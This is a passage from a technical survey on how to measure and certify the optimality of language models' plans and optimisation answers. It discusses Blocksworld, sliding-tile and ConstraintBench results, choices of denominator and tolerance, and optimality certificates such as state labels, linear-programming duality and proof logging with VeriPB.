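Finally, a model with code tools can write and run a BFS program, which is often the better choice. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models, some now old, on puzzles about rearranging items that BFS can solve in under a tenth of a second. The models reached the target arrangement in 17–42% of cases when they reasoned in text and in 76–94% when they used tools.

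The guarantee then comes from the program, provided it meets the conditions for BFS. A user can't check this from the model's summary alone. The user, or someone they trust, needs the code, the problem description the program read and the output it produced.

The word "optimal" in that output may also apply to only part of the problem. *DecompGym* (2026) is a benchmark in which language-model agents write programs for optimisation problems. Some of these programs build solutions from a limited list of patterns. They pass the list to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which finds the best combination and labels it "optimal". The label is correct for the patterns on the list, but a pattern that isn't on it might allow a better solution. The benchmark rejects the claim of optimality unless the program also proves a matching lower bound that holds for all patterns. A missing pattern, like an action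 missing from a successor function, can go unnoticed because the solution is still valid.

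## Measuring how often models' answers are optimal

A model's reported rate of optimal answers depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. In one set of Blocksworld tasks described below, the same plans give a rate of 27% if the total includes failed plans and 100% if it excludes them.

### The procedure

A sound test has six steps:

1. Establish the optimal cost of each problem independently of the model, either from a formula with a proof or with a solver that has proved its own solution optimal.
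2. Check that each answer is valid.
3. Compute each answer's cost from the answer itself and ignore any cost the model states.
4. Decide in advance how close to the optimum an answer must be to count as optimal.
5. Report validity, optimality and the optimality gap separately.
6. Count failed attempts as failures instead of leaving them out.

In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026), an answer counts only if a separate encoding of the problem confirms that it satisfies every constraint and has the best possible value. If a valid answer beats the reference optimum by more than a rounding error, the reference is wrong.

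Models often misstate the value of their own answers. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 200 business problems and recomputed the value of every answer. Each model misreported the value on 20 to 34 of the problems. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro gave a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value.

The fourth step matters because prices and distances involve decimals, which two programs may round differently. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) often uses a tolerance of 0.0001, while Tso and colleagues accept anything within 0.1% of the optimum. Plan lengths are whole numbers, so they need no tolerance. For a task whose shortest plan has 1,284 actions, a tolerance of 0.1% would wrongly accept a plan of 1,285. Loosening the tolerance from 0.1% to 5% raises the share of answers counted as optimal in ConstraintBench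 from 17.1% to 38.1%, averaged over its six models.

A single score can hide whether a model failed to produce valid plans or produced plans that were too long. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues score a valid plan by dividing the optimal length by the plan's length, and give a failed plan zero. A model that solves half the tasks optimally and fails the rest averages 0.5, the same as a model that never finds an optimal plan but always returns a valid one twice as long as necessary. *Forge* (2026), a benchmark of NP-hard problems, avoids this by reporting success rate and solution quality separately.

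The sixth step is to choose the denominator. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* divides the number of optimal answers by the number of valid answers for one rate, and by the number of all attempts for another. If a model makes ten attempts, of which four are valid and three are optimal, the rates are 75% and 30%. The first rate may be useful to someone who already has a plan that passed VAL, while someone deciding whether to ask the model at all needs the second.

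Comparing models only on their valid answers can be misleading, because each model succeeds on a different set of problems. In Cheng and Ling's sliding-tile tests, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the goal in 60.0% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 83.5%. Luna's completed solutions were closer to optimal, with an average ratio of optimal to actual length of 0.629, compared with 0.558 for Sol. The boards Luna completed were easier, needing 21.9 moves on average compared with 25 for the full set, but Luna also had the better ratio at every length, so easier boards don't explain the whole difference. When failures count as zero, Sol has the higher average, 0.466 compared with 0.377.

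*Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) reports that four models using its proposed method had a median gap of 0.0% among their feasible schedules, meaning those that satisfied every constraint. But only 15.0% to 55.3% of the schedules were feasible, depending on the model. The gaps are also measured from the best known value for each problem, which may not be the optimum.

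Replies without a readable answer also belong in the denominator. Tso and colleagues got 22 such replies out of 1,200, and in 18 of them the model had used its entire token budget on reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 13 of the 22. It gave feasible answers to 49.0% of the 200 problems, and leaving out those 13 replies would have raised this to 52.4%.

### Problems that the solver can't finish

Solvers sometimes run out of time before proving that a solution is optimal. Tso and colleagues discarded every problem that the optimiser Gurobi could not finish within its time limit. Each remaining problem has a proven optimum, but the test covers only problems that Gurobi can solve quickly.

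Suppose a model answers 100 problems and the solver finishes 60 of them. If the model finds the optimum for 40 of those 60 and for only 5 of the 40 unfinished ones, its true rate is 45%. Researchers who discard the unfinished problems would report 40 out of 60, or 67%. Discarding them can also make the reported rate too low, since problems that are hard for a solver may be easy for a model.

Discarding unfinished problems removes more than just the largest ones. According to *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimisation problems, changing a problem's structure can alter Gurobi's running time by orders of magnitude even when its size stays about the same. FrontierOR keeps the unfinished problems and uses the best solution Gurobi found as the reference. Answers can then be compared with Gurobi's, but matching the reference no longer proves that an answer is optimal.

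The solver's lower bound can settle some of these cases. Suppose the solver stops with a solution of cost 24 and a proof that no solution costs less than 21. A valid answer from a model is optimal if it costs 21 and not optimal if it costs more than 24. If it costs 22, 23 or 24, the bounds don't show whether it is optimal. Researchers can then report the optimal rate as a range. If 40 of 100 answers are proved optimal, 35 are proved not optimal and 25 are undecided, the true rate is between 40% and 65%.

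Another option is to construct problems with a known optimum. Cheng and Ling built each board backwards from the solved position, choosing only moves that increased the tiles' total distance from their goals. This made every optimum easy to prove, but it excluded boards where every shortest solution moves a tile away from its goal.

### Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld

A formula can supply the optimum even for tasks far too large for an optimal planner. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used one to test Gemini 3 Pro on four sets of Blocksworld tasks:

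- In High Towers, the model must get one block out of one of 12 towers. The towers grow from about ten blocks to almost a thousand.
- In Harvest, every tower contains one target block, and the model must stack all the targets in a given order. The number of towers rises from 4 to 207.
- In Interleaved Harvest, every tower contains two target blocks.
- In the Grand Challenge, the number of towers, their height and the number of targets all increase together.

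The prompt contained the PDDL domain, one solved example and the task. VAL checked every plan.

The smallest Grand Challenge task shows how the formula works. The goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three others cover block 16. All ten have to move, and so does block 3. Each move takes two actions, so no plan has fewer than 22. Moving the ten blocks to the table and then stacking block 3 on block 16 takes exactly 22, which is therefore the optimum. In general, if c blocks cover the targets and there are t targets in separate towers, the optimal length is

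2c + 2(t − 1)

because one target can stay where it is. (This is always an even number, but the optimal lengths listed for High Towers are all odd. The goal there is presumably to end up holding the target block, which takes one more action.) Interleaved Harvest uses a different formula.

The appendix gives these results:

| Task set | Tasks | Valid plans | Optimal plans | Optimal, as a share of all tasks | Optimal, as a share of valid plans |
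|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 48% | 100% |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 21% | 64% |
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 27% | 100% |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10% | 28% |
| Total | 174 | 61 | 43 | 25% | 70% |

According to the abstract, language models track the optimum "with near-perfect precision", which is true of the valid plans in the Grand Challenge and High Towers. Across all four sets, Gemini 3 Pro found an optimal plan for a quarter of the tasks. The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest sets, but the counts in the appendix come to 33% for Harvest and 36% for Interleaved Harvest.

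These percentages depend on how many hard tasks the researchers included in each set. Gemini solved all of the 15 easiest Grand Challenge tasks optimally, but only one of the other 18. Its rate would have been 100% if the test had stopped after the first 15 tasks, and probably about 31% if the test had included another 18 very hard ones. Results at each level of difficulty are more informative than the overall rate.

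#### Plans of the right length that don't work

Five of the Grand Challenge plans that failed had the optimal length, with 502, 540, 666, 970 and 1,284 actions. Anyone who compared only the lengths would have counted 21 optimal plans instead of 16. In High Towers, 10 of the 20 failed plans listed in the appendix also had the optimal length. A plan of optimal length can still fail if, for example, one action names the wrong block.

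Invalid plans of optimal length were even more common when Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues rewrote the tasks as abstract puzzles about points and arrows, to hide that they were about blocks. In the rewritten Grand Challenge, 14 plans were valid and optimal, and 12 of the 19 failed plans had the optimal length. The other seven were shorter than the optimum, which no valid plan can be. Optimal length is therefore evidence of an optimal plan only after the plan has passed VAL.

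#### The comparison with planners

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues also ran two planning programs on the tasks. LAMA, a satisficing planner, solved 24 of the 174 tasks, compared with Gemini's 61. A* with the admissible LM-Cut heuristic failed on every task according to the paper's main text, but the appendix shows that it solved the smallest High Towers task.

In the DeepMind tests, both planners had only 60 seconds per task, and more time might have changed the comparison. Corrêa and colleagues gave their planners 30 minutes, and in that time LAMA solved 28 of 45 Blocksworld tasks from a set with up to 477 blocks. Even in the DeepMind tests, LAMA sometimes found shorter plans than Gemini. With 8 and 10 towers in Interleaved Harvest, LAMA found optimal plans of 84 and 106 actions, while Gemini's had 110 and 132.

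If the researchers had taken the optimal lengths from the A* planner and discarded the tasks it didn't finish, only one of the 174 tasks would have remained, and they would have lost 42 of the 43 tasks that Gemini solved optimally. The formula made the test possible, although no optimal planner has confirmed its values for Interleaved Harvest.

#### Why so many of the valid plans were optimal

In every set except Interleaved Harvest, moving the blocks that cover the targets to the table and then stacking the targets in order always gives an optimal plan. A short program could do this almost instantly. A model that follows this procedure correctly returns an optimal plan without comparing it with other plans.

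Gemini's token use fits this explanation. Its successful plans took about 47 reasoning tokens per action, regardless of length. That leaves few tokens for examining alternatives, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

In Interleaved Harvest, the simple procedure is no longer enough because the two targets in a tower depend on each other. Gemini produced valid plans about as often as in Harvest, but most were too long. These 13 plans exceeded the optimal length by 20% to 46%. Gemini's optimal plans in the other sets seem to reflect a good strategy for those tasks, so a user with a slightly different task can't assume it is still optimal.

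### Business decisions in ConstraintBench

ConstraintBench tests models on decisions such as which warehouses to open, who works which shift and how to route delivery vehicles. It has 20 problems in each of ten domains. Models receive each problem in English and have one attempt to return a solution, with up to 64,000 tokens and no access to a solver. A separate program checks every constraint and compares the solution's value with the optimum that Gurobi has proved.

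The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, gave a feasible solution to 65.0% of the problems and an optimal one to 30.5%. This table gives averages for all six models. The median gap includes only feasible solutions.

| Domain | Feasible | Optimal (within 0.1%) | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0.0% | 9.41% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 56.7% | 0.03% |
| Order fulfilment | 79.2% | 10.8% | 1.16% |
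| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 34.2% | 1.32% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 42.5% | 0.00% |
| Portfolio | 66.7% | 10.0% | 1.11% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0.0% | 9.85% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 14.2% | 0.00% |
| Project planning | 8.3% | 2.5% | 4.35% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0.0% | 7.04% |

Tso and colleagues' conclusion that feasibility, not optimality, is the main bottleneck holds for the four weaker models but not for the best two. GPT-5.2-pro lost 35 percentage points to infeasible solutions and 34.5 to feasible but suboptimal ones. GPT-5.2 lost 36 points to infeasible solutions and 43 to feasible but suboptimal ones.

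The feasible solutions look better when judged by their average quality. Tso and colleagues found that this ranged from 89% to 96% of the optimal value, depending on the model. But they also point out that simple methods often get within 5% or 10% of the optimum on problems like these, and that most of the difficulty lies in closing the remaining gap. Whether that gap matters depends on the user. A company that spends $10 million a year on deliveries would save about $900,000 by eliminating a gap of 9.85%.

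The difference between feasible and optimal is clearest in facility location. The models produced 102 feasible solutions, and the best of them cost 0.80% more than Gurobi's. Tso and colleagues suggest that models follow sensible rules, such as opening cheap facilities and assigning customers to nearby ones, but that these rules don't capture the exact trade-offs.

There may be another reason for the 0%. Tso and colleagues' mathematical formulation of this domain lets several facilities share one customer's demand, but their sample prompt requires exactly one facility per customer. If Gurobi solved the version with sharing, some of its optimal costs may be impossible to achieve under the rules the models received. Suppose every facility can supply 100 units and three customers need 60 each. Two facilities are enough if they can share a customer, but without sharing each facility can serve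 only one customer, so three are needed. A model that correctly opened three facilities would appear to have missed the optimum if Gurobi's solution allowed sharing.

This could matter only where capacity is tight. In the sample problem, one facility can supply 500 units to customers who need 60 or 70, so it may not explain gaps as large as 9%. But the reference has to solve exactly the problem in the prompt, and a reader can't be sure that it does here.

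The small number of problems also makes the measured rates imprecise. By the rule of three used earlier for failures, a model that finds no optimum in 20 problems could still have a true rate of up to about 15%.

### Solving more tasks than the planners

The most impressive results for language models in planning are for producing valid plans. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them with one attempt per task and no tools. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's satisficing track, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, another classical planner, solved 204.

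The results differed widely between domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, Gemini's total fell only to 231.

Corrêa and colleagues tested only satisficing planning. In optimal planning, they write, classical planners still have a decisive advantage.

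Gemini's reasoning on Blocksworld shows how a model can have a high success rate and still produce needlessly long plans. Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. Suppose the start is a tower of 100 blocks, and the goal is to have the top block on the table and the other 99 still in place. Two actions are enough, but Gemini's method would take 198 actions to move 99 blocks to the table and another 196 to put 98 of them back, for a total of 394. VAL accepts both plans, and either would count as one solved task.

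### Choosing the next action

A test can also require a single step of an optimal plan. In *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), the model is given a state and a goal and must name an action that brings the goal closer. The test has 130 such questions from 13 planning domains.

Let h\*(s) be the length of a shortest plan from state s. An action that leads from s to t is correct if h\*(s) − h\*(t) = 1. At the start of the jug puzzle, h\* is 6. Filling the large jug leads to (5, 0), where h\* is 5, so this action is correct. Filling the small jug leads to (0, 3), where h\* is 7, so it is wrong, even though the eight-action plan begins with it.

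Kokel and colleagues store some correct and incorrect actions for each question. If a model gives an applicable action that is on neither list, they have to solve the task with an optimal planner from the states before and after that action to score it. Scoring one action can therefore be as hard as optimal planning, which is PSPACE-complete in general.

The best model, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, answered 80% of these questions correctly. GPT-4o scored 55%. One mistake makes a plan longer than necessary, because later actions can't recover the lost step. If a model had an independent 80% chance of choosing correctly at each step, it would produce an optimal six-action plan 26% of the time and an optimal 20-action plan about 1% of the time.

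These scores probably understate what the models could do. Kokel and colleagues limited most of them to 1,000 tokens per answer, which is very little for a reasoning model. DeepSeek R1 scored 36%, lower than the 47% scored by DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length before it answers.

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues tested newer open-weight models on all eight kinds of question in ACPBench Hard. The two abilities described earlier, following individual actions and reasoning about reachable states, explained the scores best, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. Choosing the next action requires both. Larger models are better mainly at following individual actions, so progress in producing valid plans may not carry over fully to producing optimal ones.

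### Results from late 2026

Some of these findings no longer hold for newer models. Kokel and colleagues concluded that even the best models had "a very long way to go before they can reliably plan", but the results of Corrêa and colleagues had already made that conclusion out of date for valid plans.

For the three strongest models in Cheng and Ling's study of October 2026, the bottleneck that Tso and colleagues described has disappeared, at least on sliding-tile puzzles. All their remaining errors were unnecessary moves:

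| Model | Reached the goal | Optimal | Average extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |

The shortest solutions in this test had 10 to 40 moves. On a separate set of boards whose shortest solutions had 50 or 60 moves, all three models still reached the goal every time, but less efficiently. They took an average of 71, 80 and 99 extra moves, so their solutions were more than twice as long as necessary.

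The success rates in ConstraintBench come from older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do on the same problems. But the gap between valid and optimal answers appears in both tests, even though they use different problems and different generations of models.

Models do much better when they write a program to solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol found no shortest solutions in the sliding-tile test, but in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) it wrote algorithms for ten classes of optimisation problem, including inventory management. In every class, its average result was better than that of the best benchmark method or within 0.1% of it. For some problems, that benchmark was the exact optimum.

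The two tests use different problems, so comparing their results doesn't show exactly how much it helps to write a program. Some answers can also be suboptimal even when the average is this close to the optimum. If an algorithm solves 99 problems optimally and misses the optimum by 5% on one more, its average gap is only 0.05%.

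## Optimality certificates that a third party can check

A certificate of optimality consists of a solution of cost C and a proof that no solution has a lower cost. For plans, VAL already checks that the plan is a solution of cost C.

People often publish a solution without a proof that no better one exists. *The Refutation Gap* follows the record for building one component of AES, a standard encryption method, from as few XOR gates as possible. (An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) The best published count has fallen from 108 gates in 2001 to 88 in 2026, and OpenAI's models helped to find the latest circuit. Anyone can confirm that a circuit works by running it. But the only known lower bound is 32 gates, which follows from simple counting, so 88 could be optimal or far from it.

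### Labels for the jug puzzle

The table that breadth-first search produced for the jugs contains everything needed for a certificate. Label each of the 12 states at depths 0 to 5 with its depth, and label every other state 6. A reader then has to check three things:

1. The start has label 0.
2. No action raises the label by more than 1.
3. Every goal state has label 6.

If all three hold, a plan of n actions can raise the label from 0 to at most n. The plan has to end at label 6, so n is at least 6. Together with the six-action plan, this proves that 6 is the minimum.

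The first check is immediate, and so is the third, because none of the 12 listed states has 4 litres in the large jug. The second takes more work, but only for the ten states labelled 0 to 4, which have 34 possible actions between them. States with higher labels pass automatically because no label exceeds 6. From (2, 3), which has label 2, the four possible actions lead to (5, 3), (0, 3), (2, 0) and (5, 0), whose labels are 2, 1, 3 and 1, so none is above 3.

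A reader can check the labels without knowing where they came from. Suppose a faulty search omits the action "pour large into small", returns the eight-action plan and labels the states with the depths it found, capped at 8. It gives (5, 0) the label 1 and (2, 3) the label 8. But pouring the large jug into the small one leads from (5, 0) to (2, 3), so the second check fails. VAL would accept the plan, but a label checker with the correct list of actions would reject the claim that it is optimal.

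The search stops at depth 6, so it doesn't find how far away the remaining states are. The cap of 6 lets it label them all 6, including states such as (4, 1) that no plan can reach.

If actions have different costs, an action of cost c may raise the label by at most c. The labels don't have to be exact distances. Given a consistent heuristic h, we can label each state s with h(s₀) − h(s), where s₀ is the start. The start then has label 0, every goal has label h(s₀), and consistency is equivalent to passing the second check. The formula replaces the table and can cover far more states than anyone could list. On the sliding-tile boards that Cheng and Ling built, it gives a lower bound equal to the length of the shortest solution.

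### Multipliers in linear programming

Linear programs have certificates of a similar kind. Suppose we want to maximise 3x + 2y, where x + y is at most 4, x is at most 2, and neither x nor y is negative. The point (2, 2) satisfies the constraints and gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10. To prove that no point gives more, take twice the first constraint and add the second:

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 2

The left side is 3x + 2y and the right side is 10. The certificate consists of the two multipliers, 2 and 1. (Since this problem asks for a maximum, the proof supplies an upper bound, and the point (2, 2) supplies the matching lower one.)

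Other multipliers can give weaker bounds. For example, multiplying the first constraint by 3 gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12. Since y isn't negative, 3x + 2y is also at most 12, but this doesn't prove that 10 is optimal.

Finding the best multipliers is itself a linear program, called the dual. If the multipliers are u and v, we minimise 4u + 2v, where u + v is at least 3, u is at least 2, and neither is negative. By the duality theorem, if a linear program has an optimal solution, its best multipliers give a bound equal to the optimum. Every such optimum therefore has a short certificate, with one number per constraint. The jug labels are also such a certificate, because finding a shortest path can be written as a linear program, and the labels solve its dual.

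The theorem no longer applies when the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose three clients of a dating agency are all willing to date one another, but each can have at most one date. Let x, y and z be 1 or 0 depending on whether each of the three possible dates takes place. Each client is involved in two of the possible dates, so x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1 and x + z ≤ 1. Adding these gives 2(x + y + z) ≤ 3, so x + y + z is at most 1.5. No multipliers can give a smaller bound, because x = y = z = ½ satisfies all three constraints and adds up to 1.5. But the number of dates is a whole number, so we can round 1.5 down to 1, which is the true maximum. This combination of adding, dividing and rounding is called a cutting-planes argument.

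### Solvers that log their proofs

McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer set out the general theory of certifying algorithms in a 2011 survey. Researchers on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) took up the practice early. A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a given formula. The solver can record its inferences as it works, so that if it finds that no assignment satisfies the formula, a separate program can check that result. The main track of the field's competition has required this record, called a proof log, for about a decade.

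Optimisation solvers also need certificates that others can check. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues point out in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* that even the most mature solvers sometimes wrongly claim that a solution is optimal. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that proof logging exposed nine such errors by Gurobi on four problems. ConstraintBench used Gurobi's results as the reference optimum.

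Planning came later. From 2017, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert developed certificates that a task has no plan. In 2023, Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson extended this work to optimal plans, and named five properties that optimality certificates should have:

- Soundness: if the verifier accepts a certificate, the plan is optimal.
- Completeness: every optimal plan has a certificate.
- Efficient generation: a planner can produce certificates with reasonable extra work.
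- Efficient verification: the checking time is polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate.
- Generality: many different planning algorithms can produce them.

Dold and colleagues assess two methods for certifying that a plan is optimal. They consider the first usually impractical because it rewrites the task as one that can be exponentially larger. The second is sound and complete, but it suits only some planners because it has difficulty with heuristics that work backwards from the goal.

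### A certificate for optimal plans

Dold and colleagues designed a more general certificate. It concerns pairs (s, c), which mean that a sequence of actions has reached state s at cost c. To prove that every plan costs at least B, the planner supplies a property of such pairs, called the invariant, and proves three lemmas:

1. Initial state lemma: the invariant is true of the start at cost 0.
2. Inductivity lemma: if the invariant is true of (s, c) and an action of cost k leads from s to t, then it is true of (t, c + k).
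3. Goal lemma: the invariant is not true of any goal state at a cost below B.

Any plan begins with a pair that has the property, and each action preserves it, so no plan can end in a goal state at a cost below B. For the jugs, the invariant can be "c is at least the label of s", and the three lemmas become the three checks on the labels.

The invariant may also be true of pairs that no plan can reach, so it is often much simpler than an exact description of the reachable pairs. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Planning*, the slides for a talk on this work, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) add the converse, that a suitable invariant always exists if no plan costs less than B.

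A program can check the lemmas only if they are in a formal language. Dold and colleagues use pseudo-Boolean constraints, which require a weighted sum of 0-or-1 variables to be at least some number. Each fact about the state is one variable. If the goal consists of facts p, q and r, then p + q + r ≥ 3 means the state is a goal state. The cost is written in binary, so c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂ + 8c₃ ≥ 6 means the cost is at least 6. A second copy of all the variables describes the state and cost after an action.

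Each lemma comes with a proof whose steps are mostly simple arithmetic, such as adding two constraints or dividing one by a number and rounding. The checker, VeriPB, only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, without searching for a proof itself.

The full procedure also uses VAL, which checks the plan and calculates its cost. The optimality verifier then takes the original task, this cost and the certificate. It checks that the constraints describe the original task, so a planner can't pass by proving a claim about an easier task. Finally, it runs VeriPB on the three proofs.

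### How A* writes the proof

A* can record nearly everything the certificate needs as it searches. When it expands state s at cost g, it adds to the invariant every pair consisting of s and a cost of at least g. When it stops with a plan of cost B, the heuristic supplies a smaller invariant for each state still on the open list, with a proof that no plan through that state costs less than B. The full invariant is the union of all these parts.

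The inductivity lemma then follows from how A* works. An action from an expanded state leads either to another expanded state, which A* reached at the same cost or less, or to a state on the open list, which the heuristic's proof covers. B is unknown until A* finds a plan, so A* writes placeholders in the proof and defines them at the end.

With a heuristic of zero everywhere, this produces exactly the capped labels for the jugs. The 12 states at depths 0 to 5 appear with their depths as costs, and every other state appears only with costs of 6 or more.

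A certificate that relies on a heuristic must include a proof of the heuristic's estimates. Dold and colleagues show how to produce this proof for two admissible heuristics. One, the pattern database, drops some of the facts from the task, solves the simpler task from every state and stores the costs in a table. A plan for the real task also works in the simpler one, so the table never overestimates the real cost. The proof has to establish this only once for the whole search, and then adds one short step for each state the heuristic evaluates. *LeanPlan* instead proves its heuristics admissible before any search begins.

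A planner that writes these proofs relies on A* being correct, but the verifier doesn't. If a bug makes the planner miss a better plan, no valid proof that its plan is optimal exists, so a correct verifier will reject whatever the planner wrote.

Dold and colleagues claim all five properties for their certificates, although generality remains a conjecture. Traytel's *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (June 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that the certificates are sound and that A* produces valid ones with both heuristics. Language models wrote much of the proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash worked on the soundness theorem under Traytel's direction, and Claude Fable 5 did the rest with little help.

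### What proof logging costs

The evidence on how much logging slows planning is theoretical. Dold and colleagues prove that logging multiplies the running time of A* by at most a constant factor, but they don't measure the factor.

Koops and colleagues ran two optimisation solvers that also use this checker, one of them in two configurations, on 875 problems from a 2024 competition. The table gives their results and those from the hitting-set study that found Gurobi's errors.

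| Solver | Median extra time for logging | Median checking time, as a multiple of solving time |
|---|---|---|
| RoundingSat | 2.7% | 1.43 |
| Sat4j, cutting planes | 2.6% | 0.54 |
| Sat4j, resolution | 9.7% | 1.33 |
| Hitting-set solver | 10.7% | 5.88 |

Some cases were far worse than the medians. One proof from Sat4j's resolution version took 338 times as long to check as the problem took to solve, and one from RoundingSat filled the 100-gigabyte disk. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025), which covers a related type of problem, reports a median logging overhead of 19%. But a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long with logging, and the researchers considered checking too slow for practical use.

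*The Refutation Gap* used a different proof format. Its median proof of a minimum circuit size was 1.1 megabytes, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. The largest proof was 301 megabytes and took 440 seconds to check. Finding the proofs limited progress more than checking them did. The solver could handle circuits with up to nine inputs, while the AES component has 32.

### Why some certificates have to be long

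Verification is efficient if checking time is polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate, so an enormous certificate can still be impractical to check. A complete table of labels for the 15-puzzle would take up about 10 terabytes at one byte per position.

A cleverer proof may be much shorter, but probably not for every task. Suppose every optimal plan had a certificate of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a plan is optimal would then be in NP. This problem is coNP-complete for plans written out in full with unit costs, so NP would equal coNP. Most researchers believe that the two classes are different. If so, no certificate format that can be checked in polynomial time has polynomial-length certificates for every optimal plan. Linear programs avoid this limitation because duality always gives them short certificates.

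Even in a hard class, some very large problems have manageable certificates. In 2006, Applegate, Bixby, Chvátal, Cook and colleagues proved that the shortest tour for an 85,900-point travelling salesman problem from chip manufacturing has length 142,382,641. The computation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. *Certification of an Optimal TSP Tour Through 85,900 Cities* (2009) describes a program and data that let others check the result.

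Their proof divides the possible tours into cases. For each case, it gives multipliers for constraints that every tour in the case satisfies, as in the linear program above. These prove that every tour in the case is longer than 142,382,640. All lengths are whole numbers, so no tour is shorter than 142,382,641. The checker doesn't have to find the cases, constraints or multipliers, which took most of the original computing time.

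### When an exact proof is out of reach

A solver that runs out of time can still prove how far its solution might be from optimal. Many solvers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, calculates a lower bound for each, and discards any case whose bound is at least the objective value of the best solution found so far. The smallest bound among the remaining cases is a lower bound for the whole problem.

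Suppose a solver has found a delivery schedule that costs $10.6 million. Three cases remain to be searched, with lower bounds of $10.0 million, $10.2 million and $10.5 million. The optimum is then between $10.0 million and $10.6 million, so the schedule costs at most 0.6/10.0, or 6%, more than necessary. It may be optimal, since the gap could come from weak lower bounds.

Solvers differ in how they calculate the gap. Gurobi divides by the cost of the solution, which gives 0.6/10.6, or 5.7%. By default, it stops and reports a solution as optimal once its gap falls to 0.01%. For this schedule, a solution labelled "optimal" could therefore cost about $1,000 too much.

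Proof logging can also certify that an optimum lies within a gap between two bounds. A VeriPB proof records a solution that achieves the upper bound and derives a constraint that no solution has a value below the lower bound.

Weighted A* lets the user choose the maximum gap in advance. It selects the state with the smallest g(s) + w × h(s), where w is a number above 1. The extra weight on the heuristic steers the search more strongly towards the goal, which usually makes it faster. If h is admissible, the plan's cost is at most w × C, where C is the optimal cost. Let n be a state on the open list that lies on an optimal plan and that the search has reached by a lowest-cost route. Its value, g(n) + w × h(n), is at most w × (g(n) + h(n)), and so at most w × C. The search would therefore select n before any goal with a cost above w × C. With w = 1.1, a plan of 22 actions proves that the optimum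 is at least 20.

The actual gap is often smaller than the general guarantee allows. In the earlier road example, S to A takes 100 minutes, A to B takes 50 and the direct road from S to B takes 200. Let h(A) be 50, the exact remaining time, and let w be 3. A's value is 100 + 3 × 50 = 250 and B's is 200, so the search returns the direct road. The general guarantee is only that this road takes at most three times as long as the best route. But A is still on the open list, and its value without the weight is 100 + 50 = 150. No route can therefore take less than 150 minutes, so the direct road takes at most 33% longer than the best route. With w = 1.5, A's value would be 175, and the search would find the 150-minute route.

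### Lower bounds proved by AI

A language model can write a certificate too. For the jug puzzle, it would only have to write the plan and the labels of 12 states.

AI systems have also proved much harder lower bounds. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 41-page preprint about the Fourier transform, a calculation used in MRI scanners, audio compression and mobile phones. Since 1965, the standard method has been the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N operations for N samples. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains the result. In the standard theoretical model, each operation forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available. The preprint proves two things about the number of operations:

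- N × (log N)^(1/2 + ε) operations are enough, up to a constant factor, for any ε above 0, however small.
- At least a constant times N × √(log N) operations are necessary.

By Maier's figures, N log N is about 20 million for a million samples, while N × √(log N) is about 4.5 million. The two bounds agree except for the tiny power ε, so they determine how fast the minimum grows but not its exact value for any given N.

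Proving the upper bound takes only one method that works, but a proof of the lower bound has to cover every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. Earlier proofs of lower bounds restricted the methods they covered. For example, a 1973 proof allowed no weight larger than 1 in absolute value, whereas the new proof allows any weights.

Both bounds have machine-checked proofs in Lean, but a further result about multiplying polynomials does not. Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the Lean proof in about four hours on a single computer and found no gaps or added assumptions. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement to 1/3, Lean's tools correctly rejected the altered statement.

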